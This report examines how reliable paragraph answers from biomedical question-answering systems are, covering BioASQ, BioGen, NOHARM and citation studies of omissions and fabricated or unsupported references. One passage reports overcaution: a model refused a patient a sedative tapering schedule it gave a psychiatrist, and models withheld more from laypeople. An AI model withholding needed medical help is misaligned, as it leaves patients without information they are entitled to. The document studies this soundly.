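# Safety and reliability of paragraph-length answers from biomedical question-answering systems used by clinicians

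## How a clinician's question becomes a paragraph of answer

A biomedical question-answering system takes a question in plain language, searches the medical literature and returns an answer of several sentences, usually with references. PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, gives clinicians a list of papers to read, while an answering system gives them a conclusion. Clinicians already use commercial products such as OpenEvidence, which appeal to them because few doctors can read ten abstracts between two patients. The danger is that these doctors also have little time to check whether the answer is right.

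Much of the public research on these systems is done through BioASQ, a project that started in 2012 and has held a competition every year since 2013. *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering* (Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues, 2015) describes a format that has changed little since. Biomedical experts write the questions. For each one, a competing system can return a short "exact answer" (yes or no, a name, or a list of names), a paragraph, or both. The experts also write a model paragraph, called the "ideal answer", which was limited to 200 words in the first competition. They later grade the systems' paragraphs by hand.

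The competition now has three phases. In phase A, systems find relevant PubMed papers and snippets, short passages that bear on the question. In phase A+, systems must answer before the organisers release any evidence. The organisers introduced this phase with the twelfth edition, according to *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026). In phase B, the organisers provide papers and snippets that experts chose, and the systems answer again. The gap between A+ and B gives a rough idea of how much a poor search worsens the answers.

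### One question, step by step

The first competition included the question "What is the mechanism of action of abiraterone?" Abiraterone is a prostate cancer drug. The expert's ideal answer was one sentence saying that the drug blocks the enzyme CYP17A1, which reduces the amount of androgen the body makes. A current system would handle the question in roughly the same way as the University of Aveiro's entry, described in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026).

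Before anyone asks a question, the team loads PubMed's records into an index. The system cannot use a paper missing from the index in its answer, and no reader would notice the gap. In the first of the four test rounds in 2026, the Aveiro index lacked about one million papers. The team discovered this only when it investigated its weak results.

Two searches then run side by side. BM25, a standard formula, scores each paper by how often the question's words occur in it, with extra weight for rare words such as "abiraterone". Dense retrieval turns the question and every paper into long lists of numbers and finds papers whose numbers are close to the question's, so it can find a paper on CYP17A1 inhibition that never uses the word "mechanism". Some of the Aveiro runs added query expansion, in which a language model first drafts a plausible answer and the dense search looks for papers that resemble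 the draft. If the draft is wrong, the search can retrieve the wrong papers. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) saw this with a similar method in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. In one child's case, the model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus B19 infection, and the search then targeted that diagnosis and retrieved no evidence for the correct one, ehrlichiosis.

Each search returns its top 100 papers, and the system merges the lists. One method takes a weighted sum of the two scores, with 0.6 on BM25 and 0.4 on the dense search. Another, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each paper's position. A paper earns 1/(60 + *r*) points for rank *r* in a list, and its points are added across lists. This favours papers that both searches found, which is usually sensible, but it can rank a paper too low if only one search found it. For example, a paper ranked 60th on both lists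 earns 2/120 (0.0167) and places above a paper ranked first on only one list, which earns 1/61 (0.0164). Further models then compare the question with each leading paper and reorder the list.

A more serious problem with retrieval is that a passage can resemble a question without helping to answer it. Kim and colleagues ran a conventional pipeline on 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams, and had medical students check the top 16 passages for each against a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Only 21.8% of the passages supported any of those facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search, which included Wikipedia, returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy. BioASQ's retrieval scores are also low, but Panou, Dimopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing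 Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA*, attribute this partly to the scoring method, which rewards matches with the small set of papers that the experts picked, even as PubMed keeps growing.

The system takes snippets from the top papers. For abiraterone, a good snippet would be the sentence that names the enzyme. The risk is that a snippet leaves out a condition stated in the next sentence, such as "in mice" or "at the higher dose". In earlier years, Panou and colleagues used snippets ranging from a few words to two sentences. They got better exact answers when they gave their models ten full abstracts instead.

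A language model then receives the question and the retrieved text and writes the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues used several models together. In one arrangement, another model scores the candidate drafts for correctness, support in the retrieved text and completeness, then picks one or merges them. In another, two to five models each start from three randomly chosen papers and exchange drafts, each labelled with how far it agrees with the others. The exchange stops when every label is "strongly agree", when the labels have stayed the same for three rounds, or when the maximum number of rounds is reached. A final model then writes the paragraph and is instructed to give a definitive answer and leave out the debate. This can hide disagreement that should have made the reader cautious, because the paragraph reads the same whether the models deadlocked or fully agreed.

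The last step is to attach references, but a reference can fail to support the sentence it is attached to. Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B, both well behind today's best models. Of the retrieved passages that the two models cited, only 41% and 43%, respectively, contained anything the answer needed. Another competition, the BioGen track of the Text Retrieval Conference, focuses on this step. According to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), the track has required systems since 2024 to link each statement to a supporting document, and in 2025 it also began to ask for papers that contradict a claim.

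Retrieval-augmented generation is the name for this design, in which a system first finds documents and a language model then writes from them. It can supply evidence newer than the model's training data and gives the reader sources to check, but it does not reliably make answers more accurate. On five sets of medical exam questions, Kim and colleagues found that conventional retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.1 percentage points and lowered that of the much stronger GPT-5.4 by 2.6. Better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of the loss, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than it did without retrieval. Their explanation is that a strong model already holds most of what textbooks and public exams cover, so the passages add little, while bad ones can still cause errors. Retrieval ought to help most with recent guidelines and a hospital's own protocols,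 which such exams rarely test.

### Copied sentences and new ones

Older systems wrote little text of their own. The baseline programs that the BioASQ organisers built for 2013 scored pieces of the source text for their likely value and selected a set of them as the summary. This method produces an extracted answer, a paragraph of sentences copied from papers. To get a yes or a no, the same programs counted the positive and negative words in the summary and went with the majority. In *Ontology-Based Retrieval & Neural Approaches for BioASQ Ideal Answer Generation*, Naresh Kumar, Kesavamoorthy and colleagues (2018) combined copying with summarization in new words. A paragraph that a language model words itself is a generated answer, and this is now the usual kind. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues reported in *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) that some teams used retrieval-augmented generation,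 and in *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) that most approaches relied on it.

A copied sentence cannot contain a drug or a dose that its source never mentioned, but its meaning can change without the sentences around it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to look for faults in 1,600 summaries that 16 copying programs had made of 100 news articles. About 30% of the summaries had at least one. The most common fault, in 15.4%, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to. In 10.7%, a linking word such as "but" was missing one of the statements it had connected. One program's summary of an article about Mount Everest put the deaths of more than 200 climbers directly before a clause about clearing rubbish, which made it seem that the clean-up had killed them.

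Those were news stories, so the rate for medical abstracts may differ. But abstracts often use phrases like "this group" and "these patients", so the same fault could occur in many places. For example, "This dose was well tolerated" may be accurate, but it doesn't help a clinician if the answer leaves out the previous sentence, which named the dose.

A generated answer can repair such breaks. The model can name the dose, join the findings of four papers in one sentence and address the question the clinician asked. But it can also add a claim that none of the papers contains, or turn "may reduce" into "reduces". Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which summaries that copied more also tended to be more faithful, so the move to generated answers made them easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the source.

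### Why a paragraph is harder to check than a word

Scores in BioASQ's 2026 results depended heavily on the kind of answer. The organisers posed 280 new questions in four rounds, and Nentidis and colleagues report the best score in each round.

| Exact answer | Measure (0 to 1) | Best scores, phase A+ | Best scores, phase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Macro-F1 | 0.935 to 1.000 | 1.000 in every round |
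| One name ("factoid") | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.400 to 0.529 | 0.400 to 0.588 |
| List of names | F1 | 0.234 to 0.484 | 0.361 to 0.654 |

Macro-F1 averages a system's performance on the "yes" and the "no" questions. Mean reciprocal rank, the factoid score, gives a system 1 for a question if the right name is first in its list of candidates, one half if it is second, and one third if it is third. The F1 for lists falls when a system omits correct names or includes wrong ones. These scores measure different things. A system that always put the right name second would get a factoid score of 0.5, so that score does not mean that half the answers were wrong. The figures are preliminary, and the lower ones may rise when the experts add synonyms and further correct names to their answer keys.

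Even so, the best systems' perfect scores on yes/no questions give far too favorable a picture on their own. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, and each round included just 11 to 21 of them. Ribeiro and colleagues report that nearly all teams scored about the same on this measure, so it barely separated good systems from middling ones. The score also doesn't show how a system reached its answer. The Aveiro entry for the first round and the system of Panou and colleagues both took a vote among several models and counted a tie as "yes".

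None of these scores measures the quality of the paragraphs. A system can earn full marks for answering "yes" and then give an explanation that would harm a patient. BioASQ classes 73 of the 280 questions, including the one about abiraterone, as "summary" questions, which have no exact answer.

Checking a paragraph takes longer than checking a "yes", partly because a paragraph contains more claims. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, split 300 answers to patients' questions into separate checkable claims and found an average of nearly 14 per answer. If each of 14 claims independently has a 97% chance of being right, the whole paragraph has only about a 65% chance of being free of error. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o had retrieved text to work from. Of its statements that cited a retrieved passage, 95% to 97% were factual, but only 62% of its answers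 contained no factual error.

The claims also differ in kind. Some are facts about a drug, and others are advice, doses, or conditions under which the advice holds. A single sentence can mix them. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of systems that explain a hospital discharge to patients, includes an instruction that combines a dose with a warning: take 100 mg of metoprolol daily for blood pressure, and do not stop the drug abruptly. If the word "not" is lost, the dose is still correct but the warning becomes dangerous advice. Conditions can be lost too. Huang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon". An automatic fact-splitter dropped the "if", as a hurried reader also can, and produced the claim that the tests are rare.

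### Omissions, unsupported statements and misleading answers

An omission is information the clinician needed that the answer leaves out. For example, an answer might give the correct dose of metoprolol but not warn against stopping the drug suddenly. Kim and colleagues point out that omissions are particularly hard to recognise because the remaining text can be coherent. Readers will notice an omission only if they already know what the answer should have included.

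A statement is unsupported if the cited source does not back it, even if the statement is true. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The study used 400 mg but did not examine which dose was safe. A reader can find this error, but only by opening the paper.

An answer is misleading if it would lead a competent reader to a wrong conclusion or action, even if every sentence is true and properly cited. Suppose a clinician asks whether a drug is safe for a patient with kidney failure, and the answer correctly reports that a large trial found few side effects. If the trial included nobody with kidney failure, the answer matches its source but may still lead the clinician to prescribe a drug that is unsafe for this patient.

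## Answers that leave out what the clinician needs

An answer can lose a vital fact at any stage between the clinician's question and the finished paragraph, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better search engine will not help if the system never prompted the clinician to state whether the patient was pregnant.

### How answers lose vital facts

The simplest cause of an omission is a search that misses the right paper. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the retrieved passages together supported only 40.7% of the facts that good answers needed (53.6% for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam-style ones).

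A language model can fill such gaps from memory, but it seems to do this less when given retrieved passages. Of the facts that the search failed to find, Llama-3.1-8B included 46.7% when it answered unaided and 39.4% when it had the retrieved text. GPT-4o's coverage of those facts fell less, but it also left out some facts that the search had found. For found facts whose supporting passage it didn't cite, coverage fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. Retrieved text probably leads a model to focus on what that text covers.

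Even when the search finds the right paper, the system may have only the abstract. BioGen, for example, gave participants in 2024 about 20.7 million PubMed abstracts and no full papers. An abstract usually gives the main result, but the dose for patients with poor kidney function, the trial's exclusion criteria and the rarer side effects are often only in the full text.

Length limits, such as the 250 words allowed in BioGen's 2025 competition, force further cuts. Technical caps on a model's output can also end an answer early. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 clinical scenarios with a cap of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the questions worded as a doctor's, and nearly all its empty replies had hit the cap. A doctor will notice an empty reply but could more easily overlook a missing final paragraph. Four of the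 five answers that Anthropic's Claude Opus gave to one psychiatrist's question stopped mid-sentence.

Systems also leave out needed information because the literature, and so their training data, is mostly about typical patients. One of BioGen's 2025 questions was "What tests might be done to verify that I have a UTI?" (a urinary tract infection). For a typical patient, the usual answer is a urine test. But the question's background note adds that this patient has flank pain and has not improved after three days of treatment. The infection may have reached a kidney or may be resistant to the drug, and a useful answer would address both possibilities. A colleague would ask about symptoms and treatment before replying, but a system that answers from the question alone will probably describe the common case and omit what applies to this patient.

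Finally, a model may have the information and withhold it. In one of Gringras's scenarios, a patient has a ten-day supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for tapering the dose in all five graded replies, but it gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. All five models that Gringras could compare left out more when a layperson asked. The average gap was 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 when a separate model did the scoring. The two versions of each question also differed in wording and in some clinical details, so the asker's profession may not explain the whole gap. Gringras also chose scenarios in which caution and clinical need conflict, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions. Still, a doctor who types a short, informal question may get the answer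 meant for a patient.

### What BioGen measured in 2024

BioGen assessed both what answers contained and what they lacked. Researchers at the US National Library of Medicine and two universities ran the track, and Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, report the results. Five teams submitted 30 runs, a run being one system's answers to all 65 questions. Assessors first decided whether each answer addressed its question at all. They then gave every sentence one of four labels:

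- Required: the answer is incomplete without it.
- Borderline: it is relevant and perhaps good to know, but the answer can do without it.
- Unnecessary: it gives general background, remarks on a lack of information in the documents, or tells people to see a doctor when they already have.
- Inappropriate: it may harm the patient. In the organisers' example, an answer says that physiotherapy reduces pain, and a patient whose pain then gets worse begins to doubt the treatment.

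The assessors also checked the citations, which is a separate matter. The two main scores for content were:

precision = required sentences in the answer ÷ all sentences in the answer

completeness = clusters that contain a sentence from the answer ÷ all clusters

Each cluster is meant to represent one aspect of a full answer. A program pools the required sentences from every run's answer to a question and converts each sentence into numbers, as dense retrieval does. K-means, a standard method, then sorts the sentences into ten clusters by similarity. A third score, harmfulness, is the share of an answer's sentences that assessors labelled inappropriate.

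Nine of the 30 runs gave an acceptable answer to all 65 questions, although an answer that only partially addressed the question counted as acceptable. Precision was between 80% and 91% in 19 runs. Eighteen runs contained no harmful sentences, and the highest rate in any run was 1.5%. Completeness was much lower, at 46.3% in the best run and 40.3% in the next best. The table shows four notable runs.

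| Team and run | Precision | Unnecessary | Harmful | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2oloo, most complete run | 82.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 46.3% |
| ielab, most precise run | 90.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 27.1% |
| ii_research, most harmful run | 69.4% | 23.4% | 1.5% | 25.1% |
| webis, most redundant run | 62.6% | 26.4% | 0% | 16.3% |

These systems used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how good today's products are. The scoring method has lasted longer than the models, and Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) kept its ten clusters for the following year in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*.

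### Why 46% does not mean that half the answer was missing

The program divided the answer to each question into ten aspects, whatever the question was. It used ten for a question about what an FBN1 mutation is, and ten for one about drugs for the most advanced stage of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). So although even the best system scored below half on completeness, it didn't necessarily leave out more than half of what its readers needed.

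K-means puts each sentence in only one cluster, so a five-sentence answer can't score above 50%, even if an expert chose the sentences. For the 2025 competition, the organisers reused expert-curated answers to 40 of the 2024 questions. Those answers contain 194 sentences, an average of 4.85 each. If every sentence was required and no two fell in the same cluster, the answers would average at most 48.5%, barely more than the best system. In practice they would probably score lower. For example, the first three sentences of the organisers' published sample answer, on iron levels in COVID-19, all discuss how the body and the virus compete for iron, and a program could easily put them in one cluster.

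The clusters are also unstable. When Gupta and colleagues recalculated completeness with borderline sentences included, three runs scored lower, including the best one, which fell from 46.31% to 46.15%. If the aspects were a fixed list, extra sentences could only raise a score or leave it unchanged, so the program probably sorted the larger pool into ten new groups. The changes are small, but a list of what a patient's doctor needs to know shouldn't depend on whether borderline sentences are included.

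The completeness measure is too generous in one respect, because its clusters come only from sentences that the systems wrote. A fact that every system missed has no cluster, so if all 30 runs had failed to warn against stopping metoprolol suddenly, no completeness score would have fallen. When some runs do include such a warning, leaving it out lowers a run's score no more than leaving out useful background. Completeness can help to compare systems that wrote answers of similar length to the same questions, but a hospital can't use it to determine how often an answer lacks something important.

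The organisers describe the task as answering clinicians, who want the information either for themselves or to pass on to patients, but 40 of the 65 questions came from people who had told the National Library of Medicine that they were not clinicians. The other 25 came from a collection based on Mayo Clinic pages, patient-education pages from the medical reference UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. The person with the COPD question wanted to know which drug was most "popular". A doctor treating that patient would need doses, interactions and reasons not to prescribe, but an assessor could reasonably label some of this information unnecessary in a reply to the patient. The 30 questions that teams had to answer in full in 2025 also came from non-clinicians.

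### Severe harm from missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised and enlarged in 2026) comes closer to clinical use because its questions came from doctors. The study began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians selected cases and altered details so that patients could not be identified. Specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and ten variants of each case that changed the description but not the right advice.

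In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a strong answer, which was to cancel the next dose, involve the oncologist, refer her urgently to an allergy specialist, order blood tests, and explain which symptoms should send her to the emergency department. An answer could omit any of these steps and still read well.

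To decide what each case required, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions, then merged the 17,278 proposals into 4,249 distinct ones. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a nine-point scale. The scale covered whether the action was appropriate and how much harm could follow from taking an inappropriate action or omitting an appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. A model judge then compared each system's answer with the rated actions.

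The study tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In an earlier version of the study, which tested a different set of models, the share was 76.6%. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in systems that performed worse overall. Even so, every model did better than a baseline that offered only reassurance, with no tests or treatment.

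The strongest reason to doubt the 80% figure is that the judge was strict, often scoring an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not expect from a written reply, although the instructions asked for them. But the judge agreed closely with physicians who graded answers by hand, and the broad conclusions held when the researchers excluded whole categories of action, including counselling. The pattern therefore looks real, but the 80% figure depends on treating each answer as a complete plan of care. A correct plan also has many more parts that an answer can omit than a correct explanation of how abiraterone works.

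The study may make the systems look too good, because the researchers added clarifying details to cases that lacked them, and a busy doctor would often leave those details out. The cases were also mostly outpatient problems of low urgency, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, objected that the study had not been peer reviewed and that its methods allowed re-tests (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*). His complaint was mainly about the score of a competitor, Doximity, whose product came first. The study reports that one system's makers asked to repeat a manual test because they were updating the system, and it gives both results. Nadler's objections don't explain why omissions were so common across systems from different companies. The cardiologist Eric Topol told Lazarus that errors of omission should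 be as close to zero as possible. Topol co-chairs Doximity's review programme, so neither he nor Nadler is disinterested.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), which compared omissions with errors at six phases of treatment, supports the finding for some tasks but not others. During work-up, when doctors decide which tests a patient needs, models omitted 33.4% of the necessary decisions and got only 0.3% wrong. In follow-up the figures were 30.4% and 1.0%. Errors were far more common in staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, with decision error rates of 29.4% for GPT-5.1 and 45.2% for the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B. This is probably because work-up calls for a list, from which a model can leave items out, whereas staging calls for a single answer. Omissions are probably the larger danger when a clinician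 asks what to do next, but not when the question has one definite answer.

Doctors also disagree about what counts as a clinically meaningful omission. *OmitEHR* (2026) is a study of a program that looks for facts missing from hospital summaries written by language models. Two clinicians each reviewed 250 possible omissions in 25 summaries. At least one considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. *First, do NOHARM* calls a harm severe only if three physicians agree, which guards against such disagreement but also excludes dangers that only two recognised.

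The scoring rules can matter even more than the choice of doctors. Gringras scored the same answers with two models. The model with the more detailed protocol found some harm from omission in 551 answers, and the other gave 477 of those a score of zero. Gringras attributes the disagreement to the second model's rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal that directs the reader to usable help. Two physicians who applied that rubric agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other. A published omission rate therefore means little without the rule for deciding when something is missing.

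### What longer answers cost

A longer answer has room for more of what the clinician needs, but a doctor who skims it may miss the sentence that matters. *First, do NOHARM* tested instructions that asked for about 200 words and others that asked for about 500. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a doctor needs 50 seconds for the shorter answer and just over two minutes for the longer one.

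In BioGen's 2024 results, the most complete run covered far more aspects than the most precise one, but 13% of its sentences were unnecessary, compared with 5%. Extra text also doesn't guarantee a more complete answer. In the most redundant run, more than a quarter of the sentences were unnecessary, and completeness was only 16.3%.

Doctors don't always use the information they are given. *First, do NOHARM* also included a randomised trial in which 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases each, with different levels of access to AI. Their plans scored higher when they could use it, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the assistant, GPT-5.4, had shown them. If they had adopted all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's advice alone. The trial doesn't show why they left recommendations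 out. The length of the advice may have contributed, but the physicians may also have been rushed or judged that the advice didn't suit the patient.

A better approach is to choose what goes into a short answer by how much harm its omission could cause. *First, do NOHARM* weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Under these weights, an answer that includes two actions whose absence could cause severe harm is worth more than one that includes twenty minor ones, and it takes far less time to read. Those two actions should also come first, where a hurried reader will see them. A second model can check the draft for gaps before the clinician sees it. In the study's tests, review by a different model gave results 2.6 percentage points better than self-review, although the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

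Some omissions should be fixed by asking the clinician a question rather than adding text. If the right drug depends on whether the patient is pregnant and the query doesn't include this, the system must either cover both cases or assume one. Replying takes the clinician a few seconds, and the answer can then be both shorter and more complete.

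## Statements that the cited sources do not support

Clinicians could find unsupported statements by opening every cited paper, but few have the time, so they often take the references on trust.

### Four kinds of citation failure

A language model working from memory writes references as it writes any other text, by predicting plausible words, so it can invent a paper by combining a real journal and a likely author with a title that fits the topic. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers could not find in four large indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%,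 partly because it declined to answer about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented.

Fabricated references are hard to spot because parts of them are real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health and supplied a DOI, a permanent link to a paper, for 33 of them. Of those links, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the fabrication.

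Another kind of failure is citing a real paper that doesn't address the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the model DeepSeek-v3 gave 163 PubMed identifiers in answers about rare neuromuscular diseases. Eleven did not exist, 135 belonged to papers from the wrong field, and only 17 were relevant. Most numbers of the right length belong to some paper in PubMed, so a wrong guess usually matches a real one. Systems that search before they write tend to make a subtler mistake, which is to cite a paper on the right drug that doesn't address the question, as GPT-4o did with the ibuprofen study.

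A reference can also support only part of a sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models to back each claim with an exact quotation from a clinical guideline. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. This happens when a model combines facts from several places, or adds one from memory, and cites only one source. In other cases the model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, or extended it from patients with diabetes to everyone.

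Finally, a true statement may cite no source. "Do not stop metoprolol suddenly" is sound advice, but without a reference the clinician must look it up elsewhere or trust the system. The model may have written the sentence from its training, or it may have had a source but not cited it in that sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added a closing summary without citations.

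Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for papers to cite for each sentence. A paper found this way may support the sentence, but it doesn't show where the sentence came from, which may have been the model's memory. A search for papers that support a finished sentence is also unlikely to find those that contradict it. Even when a model cites as it writes, the cited paper may not be the source of the statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

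### How assessors check support

An assessor splits the answer into statements, opens each cited source, and labels each pair of statement and source. BioGen treats every sentence as one statement and uses four labels:

- Supports: at least one sentence in the paper backs the statement, and no other sentence contradicts it.
- Contradicts: at least one sentence in the paper disagrees with the statement. In the organisers' example, the answer said that pain falls steadily after an operation, but the cited paper described pain that rose for three days after the first week.
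- Neutral: the paper is on the right topic but gives no reason to accept or reject the statement.
- Not relevant: the paper has nothing to do with the statement.

There is no label for partial support, so an assessor would have to choose between "supports" and "neutral" for the aspirin sentence, and two careful assessors could choose differently. The organisers added a "partially supporting" label in 2025, but for a separate task in which systems found papers for existing sentences.

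Three scores follow from the labels:

citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation ÷ all sentences

citation support rate = supporting citations ÷ all citations

citation contradict rate = contradicting citations ÷ all citations

Suppose a doctor asks how to use colchicine for a gout flare, and a system returns a four-sentence answer with six citations. The answer and the papers it cites are invented.

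| Sentence | Citations and labels |
|---|---|
| 1. Colchicine relieves the pain of a gout flare. | A: supports |
| 2. It works best if the patient takes it early in the flare. | B: supports |
| 3. A low dose works about as well as a high dose. | C: supports; D: contradicts |
| 4. Patients taking the antibiotic clarithromycin need a lower dose. | E: neutral (a gout trial that never mentions clarithromycin); F: not relevant (a paper on colchicine in plant breeding) |

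Three of the four sentences (1, 2 and 3) have a supporting citation, so coverage is 75%. Three of the six citations support their sentences, so the support rate is 50%. One of the six contradicts its sentence, so the contradict rate is about 17%.

Sentence 3 counts as covered even though paper D contradicts it, so the contradict rate is worth reporting separately. The support rate is also easy to improve without helping the reader. If the system deleted E and F, the rate would rise to 75%, but the doctor would know no more about clarithromycin. The scores also treat all sentences alike, although the unsupported one here is about the drug interaction, where a mistake could poison the patient.

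The labels also depend on how much inference the assessor allows. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and a model judge, GPT-5.5, checked 300 cited claims and disagreed mostly about small unstated inferences. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. In one example, the source said not to use a drug if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Rejecting that inference is defensible, because a drug can be ruled out below 30 and still require a lower dose at 50.

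### What BioGen found in 2024 and 2025

Gupta and colleagues published citation scores for all 30 of the 2024 runs, based on labels from human assessors. Two runs scored zero on every measure, apparently because they had no citations to judge. In Task B of the 2025 competition, systems again wrote answers with references. Gupta and colleagues completed expert assessments of 17 runs and had a language model, Llama-3.3, label the citations in every run. The table gives simple averages across runs, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

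| Runs and assessors | Coverage | Support rate | Contradict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: 28 runs, human assessors | 68% (5 to 92) | 61% (12 to 80) | 2.4% (0 to 6.1) |
| 2025: 17 runs, experts | 64% (31 to 88) | 63% (23 to 92) | 3.3% (1.1 to 6.5) |
| 2025: the same 17 runs, Llama-3.3 | 84% (46 to 99) | 89% (41 to 98) | 1.2% (0 to 4.0) |

People who checked the citations found that nearly four in ten did not support the sentence they were attached to. Few of the cited papers contradicted the sentence outright, so most of the failures were papers that neither confirmed nor refuted it. The questions and most of the teams differed between the two years, so the small changes in the results don't show progress or decline.

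The 2024 run with the highest coverage, 92.2%, came from the ielab team, which attached references after writing, but its support rate was only 73.6%. An h2oloo run had the highest support rate that year, 80.0%, with coverage of 82.8%. A system that attaches several papers to each sentence has more chances to include one that supports the sentence, but it also gives the reader more bad references to open.

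In 2025, two runs based on small Llama models of about the same size had support rates of 92.4% and 22.6%. How a team finds papers and tells the model to cite them can evidently matter more than model size. About a quarter of the sentences in the 92.4% run still lacked support.

Automatic labelling produced much higher support rates than expert labelling. For one run, from the GEHC team, experts found that 51.7% of citations supported their sentences, compared with 94.4% when Llama-3.3 did the labelling. The organisers say the two kinds of assessment showed similar trends, and the automatic scores may be good enough to rank systems roughly, but they are too high to estimate how often a clinician can trust a reference. The 23 runs submitted later in 2025 have only automatic scores. Apart from one run that scored zero throughout, their support rates ranged from 67% to 98%, and experts would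 probably have given lower figures.

### SourceCheckup and newer measurements

BioGen tests systems built for a competition. SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested seven general language models. Its questions came from the same collection as 25 of BioGen's 2024 questions. The models cited web sources in their answers, and a language model judged whether those sources supported the answers.

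*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. Gupta and colleagues note that, in an earlier version of the study, models did significantly worse on questions written by the public. The models tested are now outdated, but the results showed that a working link to a respectable website is very weak evidence that the source supports the statement.

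Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen newer models against a stricter standard in 2026. They gave every model the same sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions that those guidelines could answer. A claim passed only if the model attached an exact quotation that by itself supported every part of the claim. For claims that were only partly supported, they then searched the rest of the provided text to count how many had full support there. The table shows six of the models.

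| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully backed by the quotation | Claims fully backed after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The stronger models had read the evidence for most of their claims but quoted too little of it. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each quotation had more to support, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length. The low figures therefore measure how much checking the answer leaves to the clinician more than how often the answer is wrong.

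A model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the claims, but its judgments closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. The larger weakness is that the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines, so the evidence needed to answer them was always available. Clinicians also ask about matters that no guideline covers, and Zhang and colleagues expect models to do worse on those.

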